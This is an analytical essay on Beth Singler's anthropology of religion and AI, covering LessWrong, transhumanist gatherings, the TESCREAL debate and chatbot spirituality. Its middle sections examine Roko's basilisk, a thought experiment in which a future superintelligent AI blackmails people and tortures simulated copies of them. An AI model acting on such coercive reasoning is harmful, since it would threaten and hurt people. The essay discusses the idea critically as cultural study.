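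The view counts are only a rough measure of reach, because a view does not mean that someone watched all 12 minutes. The subject also attracts clicks. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that putting robots or AI in a headline guarantees twice as many clicks. The prize shows that the judges thought *Pain in the Machine* was a good research film, but it does not show whether viewers learned anything from it.

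Still, the first film was cheap. The £4,000 from Cambridge Shorts works out to about 33 pence for each of its 12,000 views, not counting the researchers' time, and the number of views presumably kept rising. At that price, the film would not have to teach many people very much to be worth making. This is a reason to fund short films, but it is little evidence of whether this one worked.

The school screenings were probably the best chance to find out whether the films changed what viewers knew or thought. At almost no cost, Singler could have given a random half of a year group a survey before the film and the other half the same survey afterwards. Any clear difference between the two halves would then have been due to the film, at least in the short run.

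In 2018 she also co-chaired the advisory board of a forum on ethical AI run by the RSA, a British charity, and Google DeepMind. She advised on its citizen juries, in which small groups of ordinary people hear from experts and then deliberate. Juries reach far fewer people than a YouTube video, but the organisers can ask jurors for their views at the start and again at the end.

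## Religious patterns in secular talk about AI

Singler's first research for the project was about people who mostly wanted nothing to do with religion. In May 2016, three months into the job, she gave a paper at a conference in Canterbury on implicit religion, the study of commitments and practices that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. A scholar in this field might study a football supporter who plans each week around the match and grieves with strangers over a defeat. The scholar would need to show that the commitment does some of what religion does for other people, but not that the supporter secretly believes in God.

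Singler studied a post on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for "refining the art of human rationality". Yudkowsky also works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

### Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI will one day exist, and it will aim at the greatest good for the greatest number.
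2. The sooner it exists, the more suffering it can prevent, so it would want people in its past to have hurried.
3. It cannot reach back and make them hurry, but people who predict that it will punish them for not helping may start helping now.
4. It therefore has a reason to punish anyone who knew about it and did not help. If they have died, it can build simulated copies of them from their data and torture the copies.

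A threat cannot influence someone who has never heard of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone who didn't know about it. Reading the post would therefore put the reader in danger, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look at it. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant the idea as an argument against building such an AI.

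Many readers thought of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, and try to believe it, because they risk a few pleasures and may gain eternal happiness. Any nonzero probability that God exists, multiplied by an infinite reward, is larger than any finite loss.

| | Pascal's wager | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| The being | God, who exists or not whatever people do | An AI that exists only if people build it |
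| What it wants | Belief, and a life to match | Work or money towards building it |
| Reward | Eternity in heaven | Mainly escaping the punishment |
| Punishment | Eternity in hell | Endless torture of a simulated copy |
| Effect of knowing | A chance to be saved | Exposure to the threat |

The two arguments have similar payoffs, so they share some weaknesses. A different god might punish people who believe out of self-interest, and internet users likewise proposed a rival AI designed to stop the basilisk. The basilisk argument also depends on the torture being endless, because a threat of finite torture can reasonably be ignored if it is improbable enough.

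Knowledge works very differently in the two cases, although Christianity has something like the basilisk's rule that learning about it puts a person at risk. Many theologians have held that God is more lenient with people who never heard the gospel, so a missionary's visit brings risk as well as benefit. The biggest difference, shown in the first row of the table, is probably that giving in to the basilisk makes it more likely to exist, whereas believing in God has no effect on whether God exists.

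In the abstract she posted on her blog, Singler said that her paper would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. Yudkowsky disputed it, arguing that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, and that people know far too little about a future AI for this kind of blackmail to work.

Anthropologists normally leave an argument's logic aside, as Singler does here, but judging it would have helped her case. If the argument were sound, its effect on readers would need no special explanation, because they would just be following the reasoning. If it is as weak as Yudkowsky thinks, something else must explain the effect, and a familiar religious story is a good candidate.

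Singler's main claim in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the version she published in 2018, was that communities like LessWrong set human rationality against religion, which they treat as a "derided object", while returning to religious tropes and narratives. She told The Last Word on Nothing, for its article *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" do this. She also found that people on the forum expected the Singularity, her term for the superintelligent AI itself, to have aims and act on them much as a god would.

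The resemblance is real, but members of the forum noticed it too. Some said they had first heard about the basilisk in Sunday school. They were not borrowing from religion unknowingly, and at least some of them were probably using the comparison to dismiss the idea. This fits the claim about boundaries quite well, since "that's just Pascal's wager" works as an insult only among people who look down on the wager. It fits less well with the suggestion that the community was adopting religious forms, since some members were mocking those forms.

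### How many readers were distressed?

Four hours after the post appeared, Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban lasted about five years and made the post famous. In 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and Singler writes in her published abstract that it caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum.

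Nobody seems to have counted how many people the basilisk upset. Roko had reported that one person had nightmares, and he later wished that he "had never learned about any of these ideas". But a LessWrong user called Gwern wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and that people who confidently described its victims did not know any. The phrase "at least some readers" could refer to as few as two people. The ban also stopped members from discussing their reactions openly, which would have been the best evidence.

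My best guess is that a handful of readers were badly frightened and many more enjoyed hearing about them. Even a few frightened readers can matter. In 2025 *The New York Times* quoted the blogger Ziz LaSota, who had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

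Singler's 2019 article in *Zygon* discusses the basilisk alongside a transhumanist conference she attended in the project's first weeks. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the two-day conference at an old British university. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only about 60 people came, with roughly four men to each woman. Singler joined a discussion group for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas. On LessWrong she mostly read without posting or announcing herself, which ethnographers call lurking. She anonymised the society, its speakers and the location, which protects them but makes her account hard for other scholars to check.

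One speaker, whom Singler calls E, told the audience that there was "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings". He expected technology to make people happier from birth by raising their usual mood. Someone brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that low mood goes with subordination and defeat, so happier citizens would be more active and change who holds power. The discussion moved on to "posthumans" who would live among the stars and might not be recognisably human. Speakers described Earth as disposable, though she notes that not all transhumanists think so.

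Singler uses this as her example of existential hope, the expectation that technology will save and improve humanity. She compares it with early Christian belief as summarized by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology. In his summary, God overthrows the oppressors, creates a perfect new world and raises the righteous in glorified bodies, a role that technology filled at the conference.

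Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God. They strongly denied it. She still thinks that transhumanists draw on religious language and ideas, "perhaps unconsciously". She may be right, but people's denials can't count against a borrowing they are unaware of, so she would need another test, such as comparing transhumanists who grew up in different religions or in none. If the Christian pattern is inherited, it should be weaker among those raised without Christianity.

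LessWrong is Singler's main example of existential despair, the expectation that technology will dominate humanity or end it. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without religion. Many members had therefore probably learned about hell at home or at school before they encountered the idea on the forum. Singler also quotes people on Twitter, including one who said in June 2018 that they would choose not to have children if an AI were going to torment them "in a Roko's basilisk way".

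Singler studies both cases through what she calls an "anthropology of anxiety", which involves looking for incidents of fear, describing the forms they take, and relating them to the surrounding culture. For example, after a 2018 video showed a Boston Dynamics robot leaping over obstacles, people on Twitter posted short expressions of dread, jokes about the *Terminator* films, and memes. LessWrong members expressed their fears in long philosophical arguments.

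To explain the fear, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who linked taboos to "matter out of place", such as garden soil on a dinner plate. Singler proposes that AI makes people anxious because they perceive a mind where they do not expect one, or "mind out of place". The basilisk is also out of place in time, because it seems to act on people before it exists.

This explains unease about a leaping robot better than it explains fear of superintelligence. People who fear superintelligence are mostly afraid of what it would do, and explaining fear of an expected disaster doesn't require a theory of categories.

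Singler also argues that anxiety underlies the hope, because people who long for an end to suffering are worried about the world as it is. That is true of E, but also of anyone who wants to cure malaria. If hope and fear both count as anxiety, it is hard to say which attitudes would not.

More usefully, Singler observes that both groups ask people to act. E told the young academics in his audience to do more than write journal articles. Some people accused the basilisk's promoters of trying to raise money for MIRI. In effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, people who sign a pledge promise to give at least a tenth of their income. Singler calls this a form of "secular tithing".

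"Despair" is a poor name for much of this, because someone who gives money to make AI safe has not despaired. When Singler presented the comparison in Belfast in August 2016, her title used "distress" instead, which fits the frightened readers better. In a later article for the Sea of Faith Network, she treats hope and despair as the extremes of a spectrum and says she has thought a lot about where her own view falls. The spectrum works better, because most people who worry about AI also hope for something from it.

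### Prophets, oracles and evangelists

Singler brought the argument to a wider audience in *fAIth* (2017), an essay in Aeon magazine. It describes the keenest believers in AI as "aggressively secular" people whose language is "eerily religious". Excerpts reposted as Singler's *Why is the language of transhumanists and religion so similar?* (2020) liken the Singularity to an all-knowing being or a moment of rapture, mind uploading to an escape from the flesh, and an eternal simulation of suffering to hell.

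The essay also suggests that these believers scorn religion because they think knowledge accumulates over time, which would make old books out of date and religion a leftover for science to replace. Religious people, by contrast, often see old books as the foundation of knowledge.

Some of the evidence in the list is weaker than it looks. In the passage that RealClearReligion's *The Language of Transhumanists Is Eerily Religious. Why?* reproduces, the label "prophet" for the Google executive Ray Kurzweil comes from the media, so it is evidence about journalists. A technology "evangelist" is often someone whose job is to promote a product, and the word has probably lost most of its religious meaning in that setting. The belief that a mind can leave its body and live for ever is much better evidence, because the similarity to religion is in what people expect to happen.

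### Does the resemblance make it a religion?

A writer in The New Atlantis objects that the religions of the Bible are about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects certain behaviour, and that transhumanism is about none of these. This is a good objection to calling transhumanism a religion in the biblical sense, but it does not apply to implicit religion, which does not require a God. However, implicit religion is broad enough to include football supporters, so placing transhumanists in that category reveals little about them.

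Other scholars go further than Singler. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, write that scientists and entrepreneurs who advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work" and compete with other religious workers. Their argument rests partly on Geraci's earlier reading of books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found that both split mind from body, feel alienated by the limits of biology, and expect a new world in which people escape those limits. Geraci's reading gives Singler's two cases some support because it draws on different material.

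The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further, treating the basilisk as a larger and more influential community of belief than Way of the Future, the AI church founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski. That seems wrong if Gwern was roughly right about how few members took the basilisk seriously. Many people know the story, but that doesn't make them a community of believers.

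The philosopher Émile P. Torres makes perhaps the boldest claim, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), that transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four related outlooks are effectively a "secular religion" that has shaped all the major AI companies. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that too, so Torres knows both from experience, though that experience may also make the two look more alike.

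Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that the grouping hides an important disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan grants that the camps have a lot in common, and explains their quarrels by saying that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". Brennan knowingly uses a religious comparison here, which makes the boundary look less strict than Singler's account of LessWrong suggests.

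In a transhumanist reply, *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, John Messerly (2018) argues that saying unicorns exist is very different from using biotechnology to create them, because the first is fantasy and the second is an engineering project. He is right that the two claims need different evidence, but an engineering project also needs some idea of how to proceed, and nobody yet knows how to upload a mind. Messerly also calls popular religions delusions, yet says that transhumanists, like believers, want "infinite being, infinite consciousness, and infinite bliss". This makes his reply a clear example of the religious patterns Singler describes in secular talk.

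These religious patterns don't settle whether the predictions are true. People have told stories about divine floods for thousands of years, and real floods also happen. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Moynihan finds many Christian echoes in talk of superintelligence but insists that the risks are "very real". He also distinguishes an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from human extinction, which would end that order and leave nobody to care. By that distinction, a simple fear that AI will kill everyone is less religious than it sounds, while the basilisk is very religious because it judges and punishes people.

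Moynihan thinks the religious echoes in talk about AI should make people check for distortions, such as the expectation that a well-designed AI will bring history to a perfect and final end. It seems right to use Singler's findings the same way, as a reason to re-examine an argument and not as a substitute for examining it.

The two groups are also too alike to show how common the patterns are. Most people at the conference were young men. Respondents to the LessWrong survey had an average age of 28, and about five were assigned male at birth for every one assigned female. Singler presents the groups as two examples, which is enough to show that the patterns exist, and asks for more research.

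### What religious people make of AI

The September 2016 course had offered only Christian responses to AI, so Singler's next project was broader. In May 2017 she co-founded the "Faith and AI" project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Until June 2019 she organised workshops on ethics and social issues with leaders from various faiths at St George's House, Windsor Castle (Singler, 2026). Including other faiths was a sensible correction, although leaders are not always a good guide to what their congregations think.

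Her later interviews cover much that the Christian focus had left out. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, she says that futurists draw mostly on Western European Protestantism and on a very reduced idea of God as all-knowing and all-powerful. Some Hindus connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who is to come at the end of the present age. Some Muslims ask whether a prohibition on making human-like things forbids the pursuit of AI.

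Singler also describes technologists from Arabic-speaking countries who want to digitise more Arabic texts so that language models do not leave out Islamic perspectives. Islam places great weight on the exact wording of sacred texts, so she asked them whether it was a problem that a language model breaks a text into fragments and produces new text from probabilities. She wondered whether older systems with fixed outputs would suit such texts better. This worry is more specific than any in the debate about gods and apocalypses, and engineers could address it.

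People often ask Singler which religion is most likely to accept or reject AI. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she told the student interviewer Brickell that the question is "very wrong-headed" because it treats each religion as a monolith, when even the most hierarchical ones contain disagreement. She is right that a religion such as Islam doesn't itself accept or reject AI. But it would still be worth knowing if a survey found that members of one religion use chatbots more than members of another. A better question is which believers accept which uses, since the same person may welcome a machine that translates sermons and object to one that hears confessions.

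Singler's recent research is on people who find gods or spiritual truths in their conversations with chatbots. Her CV lists a 2026 chapter on "LLM-Theisms" (LLM stands for large language model) and a forthcoming one on new religious movements around AI. She told Brickell that the new AI gods fall into existing types, even when people claim that they bring new revelations. Chatbots recombine the material they learned from, so their output can seem original to someone who doesn't know much religion or mythology. Some of these people know that humans made the gods but are enthusiastic about the gods' messages anyway, which reminds Singler of the pagans of the early internet.

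Unlike the LessWrong members she studied in 2016, who mocked spiritual language, these people embrace it, so little about their religion is implicit. The AI also plays a different role. The basilisk was a story people told each other about an AI that did not exist, whereas a chatbot can itself supply the religious material, to one person at a time.
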